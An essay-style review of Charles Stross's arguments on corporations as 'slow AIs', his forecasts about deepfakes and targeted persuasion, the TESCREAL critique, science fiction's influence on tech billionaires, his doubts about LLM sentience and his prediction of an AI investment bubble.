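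Regulatory lag means that a rule arrives after the technology has moved on. A European rule requiring websites to warn users about cookies, the small files that track them, took effect in 2011, when sites already had other ways to track people. The European Court of Justice did not rule that Uber was a taxi service until December 2017, eight years after the company was founded. Stross pointed out that taxi drivers can go hungry during such a long delay.

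He thought that law would cope even worse with software, which can change faster than any process that depends on people. Although he mocked Musk's fears, he spent most of the second half of the talk on harm from software, and he offered the history of companies as a guide to that harm.

In Stross's account, advertising links the old AIs to the new ones. When the web reached the general public in 1995, its builders assumed that charging people for each use would cost too much, so they funded it with banner advertisements. But people have only 168 hours a week, and a cat owner won't buy dog biscuits however often they are advertised. Advertisers therefore had to learn who each person was, and sites had to keep people looking. Because people attend to threats and horrors as readily as to pleasant things, software tuned to hold attention shows them plenty of both. An industry that already maximized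 attention had paid for software that does it far better. Stross called the choice of advertising a "terrible design decision", though by his own account it was more a habit that many firms fell into while looking for income.

### What he forecast

Stross named four technologies that he thought would warp societies even more than companies had: political propaganda aimed at individuals, fake video, software designed to be addictive, and apps that organize mobs. He also thought prediction had become harder. He used to estimate that 90% of the world ten years ahead already exists, 9% is predictable and 1% is not, but in 2017 he put the shares at 80%, 15% and 5%. In 2019 he gave 85%, 10% and 5%, so the figures are impressions rather than measurements.

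Stross's forecast about video proved largely accurate. He said that within a decade almost anyone would be able to fake a convincing video. He also said the "smart money" view was that by 2027 nobody would be able to believe any video without a cryptographic signature tracing it to the camera. By 2025, ordinary users could make realistic video with sound from a written description, using tools such as Google's Veo 3.

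Political campaigns also used the technology. In April 2023 the Republican National Committee released an advertisement with AI-generated images of a second Biden term. In October 2025 the party's Senate campaign committee posted a fake video of Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, in which he appears to speak a line he had given to a news site. Stross was right about the technology and its political use, but these examples don't show how many viewers were deceived or whether people have stopped believing genuine video.

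Stross's forecast about targeted persuasion relied on a bad example. He said the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had pioneered using deep learning to find persuadable voters and could work out people's affiliations from their social media activity with 99.9% precision. The first commenter on the published talk asked whether the firm was really a "ramshackle scam" that the campaigns had largely ignored. Someone replied that it hardly mattered, because "the real thing will be along soon enough". Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, ended an investigation of Cambridge Analytica in 2020 and reported that the firm had mostly used widely available methods and that some of its own people had doubted the results.

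AI has since become persuasive, but precise targeting seems to matter less than Stross expected. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 people, in which the way developers trained and prompted chatbots increased their persuasiveness more than tailoring their arguments to each person did.

The mob app is the weakest of the four. Stross imagined a game that trains players to work in teams, feeds them propaganda for months, and then rewards them for attacking whoever "the app developer hates". He said the developer would be just a paperclip maximizer, not an extremist. A commenter asked what company would want its users to attack people, and suggested that the developers would still have to be Nazis. Stross's wording supports the commenter, since a developer who hates somebody has a motive other than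 revenue.

He said he had no remedy for any of this. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, he settled on a more mundane danger, which he summed up as "computer says no": opaque systems that encode people's prejudices and make decisions nobody can appeal against.

### Chiang's and Doctorow's versions

Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, published a similar argument the same month, and Stross said he found it halfway through writing his talk. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, started from Musk's example of an AI that covers the planet in strawberry fields after being told to pick strawberries. Chiang found it odd that a machine could outthink every human and never consider whether its plan was a good idea. He called this missing ability "insight" and said that companies lack it too. The people who run them have it, but the market doesn't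 reward them for using it. He concluded that technologists who feared AI were imagining their own way of doing business, and he hoped that companies would come to recognize the consequences of their actions.

The novelist Cory Doctorow, writing about Stross's talk in Boing Boing (2017), grouped the three of them together. He described companies as machines that put one kind of growth above every moral consideration, and said technology billionaires project their fear of these machines onto computers. Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang* (2017) had already summarized Chiang's essay in those terms, as Musk's "repressed terror of runaway corporations".

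Stross said less than that when he called Musk "mirror-blind", meaning only that Musk had missed the resemblance. He and Doctorow also told the history differently. Doctorow blamed financial deregulation for making growth the highest virtue in technology firms. Stross thought this was right but hard to separate from his own account of advertising. He remembered investors as latecomers to the dotcom boom, with venture capital scarce in most places until late 1998.

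In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepted that companies and future AIs are both non-human optimizers and will resemble each other in some ways. He rejected the conclusion that fears of AI are therefore foolish. He pointed out that stars are fusion reactors, and nobody takes that as proof that people will never build one. Several readers protested that Chiang was writing about capitalism, not AI. They were right about his emphasis, but Chiang did say that fears of AI needn't reflect a real threat, and Alexander was right that the analogy doesn't support this. If anything, one powerful optimizer that ignores human welfare is a reason to worry about the next. Another reader noticed that Alexander's objection largely doesn't apply to Stross, who used companies to predict what AI will do.

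### Where companies and AIs differ

A different problem with the analogy as a prediction is that companies rely on human brains. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between collective intelligence, speed, and quality of thought. Companies have a lot of collective intelligence. They can design every part of a phone at once because the work divides into pieces small enough for people to handle. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity.

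Adding people improves work that can't be divided only slowly. For example, a company might ask its staff for plans and pick the best. If the quality of the plans follows a bell curve, the best of 100 independent plans lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Ten times as many people add only 0.7 standard deviations. The real gain is smaller, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers have to recognize the best plan. A company is therefore a poor guide to an AI that thinks faster and better than its overseers, and the slowness in Stross's term "slow AIs" is part of what makes companies controllable.

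Unlike a paperclip maximizer, a company is also subject to human checks. Courts can fine it, customers can leave it and staff can refuse its orders. Stross's examples of regulatory capture and lag show that these checks can fail, but seat belts show that they sometimes work.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), is about how long these will go on working. It doesn't cite Stross, but it does cite a 2021 paper by Leggett that describes companies as machines with a single purpose. It argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without people. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. Governments funded by oil tend to listen to their citizens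 less.

If AI can do the work more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to use it, and those that hold back will lose out. People could lose their influence this way without any AI plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues thus give a reason to think ordinary companies are a mild case, because their need for human workers and customers has limited the damage, and AI may remove that need. Stross had noticed the incentive in 2019, when he said companies gain efficiency by replacing "fallible and fragile human components" with automated ones.

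*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people steadily lose power. If progress stalls, companies will still need people for work the machines can't do, and those people will keep some of their power to refuse.

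## Technology billionaires and language models, 2023 to 2026

In 2017 Stross mocked Elon Musk for fearing a paperclip maximizer while running companies that resembled one. In his talk "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus", given in Stuttgart in November 2023, he asked where Musk and other technology billionaires had found their ambitions, and he blamed science fiction writers like himself. Werdmuller's *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus* (2023) quotes the talk's opening, in which Stross offers "a heartfelt apology" for his part in the rise of Silicon Valley's oligarchs. The talk's title comes from a 2021 joke by the writer and game designer Alex Blechman, in which a novelist invents the Torment Nexus as a warning and a technology company proudly builds it.

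### Entertainment as a road map

Stross made the argument more briefly the next month in a Scientific American essay, *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction…*. He argued that science fiction writers make their living by entertaining readers whose expectations were shaped by earlier writers. They therefore recycle old material, including its biases, and "any foresight is strictly coincidental". He compared the genre to a large language model trained on the output of earlier LLMs. Some of its young readers later became very rich and began funding the things they had read about. In the talk, as quoted by Willison (2023), Stross said they "mistook a dystopia for a road map".

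Stross traced the biases to American magazines. Hugo Gernsback, who launched *Amazing Stories* in 1926, combined capitalist success stories with frontier colonialism and a faith that technology solves everything. John W. Campbell, who edited *Astounding* from 1937 to 1971, promoted Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov. Stross also called him "racist, sexist and a red-baiter".

Stross named five billionaires. Mark Zuckerberg had spent $10 billion on the metaverse, a virtual world from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. Musk wants to colonize Mars, and he lands his rockets on barges whose names come from Iain M. Banks's novels. Peter Thiel funds research into AI, life extension and "seasteading", which means building settlements at sea. He co-founded Palantir, whose name comes from *The Lord of the Rings*, and he told the *Atlantic* that he wanted to be immortal like Tolkien's elves. Jeff Bezos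 prefers 1970s plans for giant habitats in orbit. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, had published a "techno-optimist manifesto" in favour of unregulated capitalism, though Stross didn't say which stories were behind it.

In Stuttgart Stross also blamed science fiction for the agenda of the AI Safety Summit that Britain had just held at Bletchley Park. In an extract in coredump3's *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023), he accuses very rich people of manipulating investment markets with "shadow puppets" based on half-remembered stories. This is hard to reconcile with his claim in the rest of the talk that billionaires mistake novels for plans, because people can use a story to impress investors without believing in it. Each charge may be true of different billionaires, but Stross didn't say which.

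### Do novels cause investments?

A reply to the essay on the technology site HackerNoon accused Stross of choosing a few writers from one period to fit a story about bad billionaires. It said science fiction offers nobody a blueprint, and that shoppers in a supermarket don't talk about living on Mars. The remark about shoppers is irrelevant, because Stross was writing about people who can afford rockets. The reply's example of J. D. Bernal is stronger. His book *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) discussed space colonies and redesigned human bodies. Bernal was a scientist and the book is nonfiction, so a billionaire could have picked up these ideas without reading fiction.

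Showing that a novel caused an investment would require evidence that the investor met the idea in fiction before wanting to build it, that the plan copies something specific to the story, and that ordinary business reasons wouldn't have led to the same plan. Stross's examples vary in how well they meet this standard. Zuckerberg's metaverse took its name from *Snow Crash*, but Facebook also had a commercial motive, since its apps ran on phones that Apple and Google controlled and it wanted its own platform. The names of Palantir and Musk's barges are evidence of what their owners like to read, but not of why anyone built the company or the barges.

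Of the billionaires, Bezos fits Stross's account best on timing, because he told a newspaper when he left school in 1982 that he wanted to build hotels and colonies in orbit, long before he had a fortune to justify. But the best-known 1970s plans for such colonies came from Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who presented them as engineering. Andreessen's manifesto paraphrases the Italian futurist F. T. Marinetti, which fits Stross's claim that Gernsback's fiction and Italian futurism had much in common, but its source is also nonfiction, another manifesto.

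A further difficulty is that technology leaders often name Banks when they say what they read. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects their statements. Musk has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described. Bezos calls Banks "a huge personal favourite", and Zuckerberg chose one of the novels for his reading club. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, thinks Banks's series gives the best picture of life after human-level AI, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, cited it in an essay on what AI could achieve.

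Banks was a socialist who hated the super-rich. His Culture novels describe a society without money or compulsory work, run by mostly benevolent machines. Readers who admire that society haven't mistaken a dystopia for a road map, and they didn't get Campbell's politics from the novels. Bezos couldn't have read them as a child, because he was 23 when the first one came out in 1987.

Boucher and McAvan conclude that fiction supplies technology leaders with ready-made visions and justifications, but they do not treat it as a strict cause of what the leaders do. This is more plausible than Stross's version, and it explains how men with anti-union companies can enjoy a socialist utopia, since they adopt its helpful machines without its politics. Fiction still has some influence in this account, because a shared picture of the future helps a company recruit staff and raise money. Werdmuller's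 *Charles Stross on tech oligarchs trying to build the torment nexus* suggested funding more utopian stories for leaders to draw on, but this account gives little support to that remedy, because the leaders already had Banks.

### TESCREAL

Stross calls the billionaires' ideology TESCREAL, an acronym coined by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human bodies and minds with technology, and cosmists expect humanity's descendants to spread through the universe and transform it. Rationalism here means a movement that tries to reason better and worries about AI, and effective altruists look for the ways to do the most good. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace all seven to 20th-century Anglo-American eugenics.

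Stross was hardest on longtermism. In an extract on the blog Turn and Work, *…ever wonder why the 21st century feels like…*, he defines it as the belief that we should discount harm to people now if this brings us closer to colonizing the universe. Longtermists themselves would say only that improving the far future is a key moral priority. But he worries that their arithmetic can make almost any present sacrifice look small. Boucher and McAvan cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10⁵⁸ digital lives. Raising the chance of such a future by one in 10⁴⁰ would then be worth 10¹⁸ lives on average, more than 100 million times the number of people now alive.

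The same calculation can also support caution, because an AI that wiped out humanity might destroy all of those future lives. Many longtermists draw that conclusion, while Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk" among the ideas it opposes. The acronym covers both sides, so it can't explain what either does about AI.

Defenders of the groups have made related complaints. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023), likened the theory to a conspiracy theory and defended a left-wing tradition of futurism. Ozy Brennan's "The 'TESCREAL' Bungle" (2024) objected to treating groups with different beliefs as a single movement. The groups do overlap in membership and history, and Stross saw some of that overlap himself on the extropians' mailing list. This partly answers Brennan's objection, but it doesn't show that the groups have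 a common programme.

### A religion in disguise?

The comparison with religion predates the acronym, and other people had applied it to Stross. Crooked Timber's *Why you should read Charles Stross* (2009) described "a distinctly religious echo" in fiction set after the singularity, including his, and compared its writers to Saint Paul. In July 2011, shortly after his three arguments, Stross wrote a post called "Federov's Rapture" about Nikolai Fyodorov, a 19th-century Moscow librarian and Russian Orthodox thinker. Fyodorov taught that humanity's common task was to resurrect all the dead by scientific means and to settle other worlds to make room for them. Stross called his writings "one of the taproots of Extropian thought".

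LessWrong readers called this guilt by association in *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture* (2011). One asked whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was one. Another wrote that Fyodorov matters only if modern transhumanists share some mistaken belief of his, and that one can't assume transhumanism is the mistake. A third complained that Stross never said whether he thought transhumanism was wrong. That complaint is fair, but it also weakens the charge of guilt by association, because Stross hadn't yet drawn the inference the readers objected to.

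According to The Space Review, an online magazine about spaceflight, Stross said that for some people the singularity had become a "secular religion" in which AI turns us into AIs and we all ascend to heaven. In his 2017 talk he called transhumanism "a warmed-over Christian heresy". In 2025 he told AFP that TESCREAL results when bright, technically minded former Christians "reinvent religion". He described Christianity as a template for religions that combine ideas from many sources, and said TESCREAL does the same with ideas about technology.

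Where the belief came from is a separate question from whether it is true. The historical claim has some support. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the pioneer of rocket theory, studied in Fyodorov's library as a teenager, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel later published a cosmist manifesto. But Goertzel's manifesto appeared in 2010, after the extropians' heyday, so it can't show where they got their ideas. I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines doesn't depend on Fyodorov, and much of the rest could have come from Bernal, a secular source. The description "former Christians" also doesn't fit everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family.

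Proving where the belief came from wouldn't make it false, just as astronomy isn't false because it owes a good deal to astrologers. The history can reasonably make us trust the believers' confidence less, because if the story attracts people by promising immortality, their conviction is little evidence that it will happen. Critics still need to answer Good's argument separately. Stross recognized this in 2001, when he acknowledged the singularity's resemblance to the Rapture but still defended the idea on its merits.

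In the AFP interview he described a story he was writing, in which distant descendants of humanity fight holy wars over who will set the rules in an "AI upload heaven" that nobody has built. "What if there is not a singularity but everybody believes in it?" he asked. A year later some of the people building AI said the singularity had begun. A Medium article excerpted in oook.info's *August 2026 AI links* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The article also quotes Hassabis, who said in May that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity", and a post by Musk that read "We have entered the Singularity".

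Stross was therefore right that the industry's leaders were using the extropians' vocabulary. The quotations don't show that Altman or Hassabis got the idea from a novel, or that they treat it as a faith. They had seen AI make rapid progress and they had products to sell, and either would be reason enough to use the word.

### Minds in text

In his summer 2026 essay "On the non-use of AI in my writing process", Stross sees no reason to credit LLMs with sentience, because they are "word-association mechanisms with no embodiment" and can't connect the text they process with anything in the world. He argues that people think otherwise because we are quick to look for an intention behind whatever we notice, so we expect a mind to have produced any text we read. He says this habit helped our ancestors, for example when they found droppings, saw that the gazelles had gone, and assumed there were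 lions about.

Stross's example is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It followed simple rules, often turning what users typed back into questions, and Weizenbaum was disturbed to find people confiding in it. ELIZA shows that a strong impression of a mind is poor evidence of one, but it doesn't rule out a mind in a system that works very differently. Stross's case against sentience therefore depends on embodiment.

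Stross overstated how cut off language models are from the world outside their training text. Many current models take in pictures and sound as well as text, and AI agents run programs and check whether they work. Nobody knows whether this kind of connection to the world could produce feeling, or whether feeling requires a body. Stross may well be right that LLMs feel nothing, but his argument doesn't establish it.

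Hassabis has a similar-sounding doubt, but it is about ability. In another article on the oook.info page, Alberto Romero describes Hassabis's belief that language alone won't lead to human-level AI, which will need models that simulate the world. A machine could have great ability without feelings, so the mathematical proofs of 2026 don't count against Stross's view on sentience, though they count heavily against what he wrote about human-equivalent AI in 2011.

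### Why he stays away from the tools

Stross's practical reasons for avoiding LLMs are easier to check. *Two Sci-Fi Authors Just Explained, in Plain Terms, Why They Won't Touch…* (2026), an article by Writeo, a company that sells writing software, reports his worry that if he discussed a story outline with a chatbot, the chatbot's maker might train its next model on it, and that model could give someone else a similar story. In an earlier post, he refused to open a ChatGPT account because he thought hackers would eventually obtain the user list, and that appearing on it was "potential career poison" for a novelist.

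The novelist John Scalzi (2026) reported in July that a much-discussed debut novel had lost its chance of publication and a film or television deal after people suspected its author of using AI. Publishers and film companies feared they might not be able to register the copyright. Even so, a third of the British novelists surveyed in a Cambridge study already used generative AI in their writing process, according to Gulf Today's *The authors who admit to using AI* (2026). The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work entirely* reports that 59% of novelists surveyed said companies had trained LLMs on their work without permission or payment, and 39% said AI had already reduced their income. These figures are self-reported, but they help to explain why fellow writers treat AI use as a betrayal.

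Tim Boucher, a writer who has sold dozens of short books made with AI tools, replied to the "career poison" remark that he found this attitude stupid. He wrote that an alien intelligence had landed on Earth, and the people best suited to interrogating it were covering their eyes and wishing it away. If they stayed out, he argued, people with doctorates in mathematics would decide how it develops. Boucher assumed that LLMs are intelligent, which Stross denies. His complaint still holds without that assumption, because a novelist could learn a lot from how these systems affect their users. Stross spent time among the extropians before writing *Accelerando*, but he has refused to look at LLMs as closely.

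Stross could use an LLM for research without an account. Some models run entirely on the user's own computer, so no company collects his outlines or keeps them in a database that hackers could steal. That would leave only the damage to his reputation, which is a reason to keep quiet about using an LLM but not much of a reason to avoid it.

### The bubble

In *The pivot*, posted on 17 October 2025, Stross predicted that running such ready-trained models on people's own machines would become the normal way of using AI. He thought LLMs were useful only to a "limited extent", and he expected a financial collapse that would make those of 2000 and 2008 "look like storms in a teacup". *The pivot* is mostly about the end of the fossil fuel economy, but it also ties the AI boom to the end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. For decades, investors could count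 on computers getting much better every few years. As that progress ends, he argued, their money has rushed into the few things that still use all the computing power available. He compared AI data centres to Bored Apes, the cartoon pictures that speculators traded as digital tokens in the early 2020s.

In a Hacker News discussion of the post, one commenter listed forecasts of disaster Stross had made about Brexit, including imminent Scottish independence and supermarkets running out of food. The list is a little unfair, since the food warning was about Britain leaving the European Union without a deal, and it left with one. It is still a reason to discount his estimates of how bad things will get. Another commenter agreed that AI was in a bubble but thought it had formed around "some very real and powerful change", as the dotcom bubble had.

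The novelists' habits support the second commenter. Most of those in the Cambridge study expected AI to drive down their income, but a third already used it in their writing process, whereas people did not buy NFTs to get work done.

A bubble can still form around useful products, though, because it depends on what investors pay compared with later profits. DSHR's Blog (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had been valued at around $750 billion in its last funding round and had postponed a stock market listing meant to value it at $1 trillion or more. Such prices make sense only if OpenAI's profits eventually become very large.

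A fall could also spread to Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia, which, according to the blog, count the rising value of their stakes in AI companies as income. If OpenAI had to sell shares at a lower price than before, the three companies would have to report losses, which would push down their own share prices.

The collapse hadn't come by early December 2026, though Stross had set no date for it. Jared James Grogan's "The End of the Foundation Model Era" (March 2026), quoted on DSHR's Blog, makes a case somewhat similar to Stross's forecast about local models. The paper argues that the era of large general-purpose models, roughly 2020 to 2025, is over, and that open models, which anyone can download, are part of the change. But companies can run open models in data centres too, so the spread of these models wouldn't by itself move the work to people's own machines.
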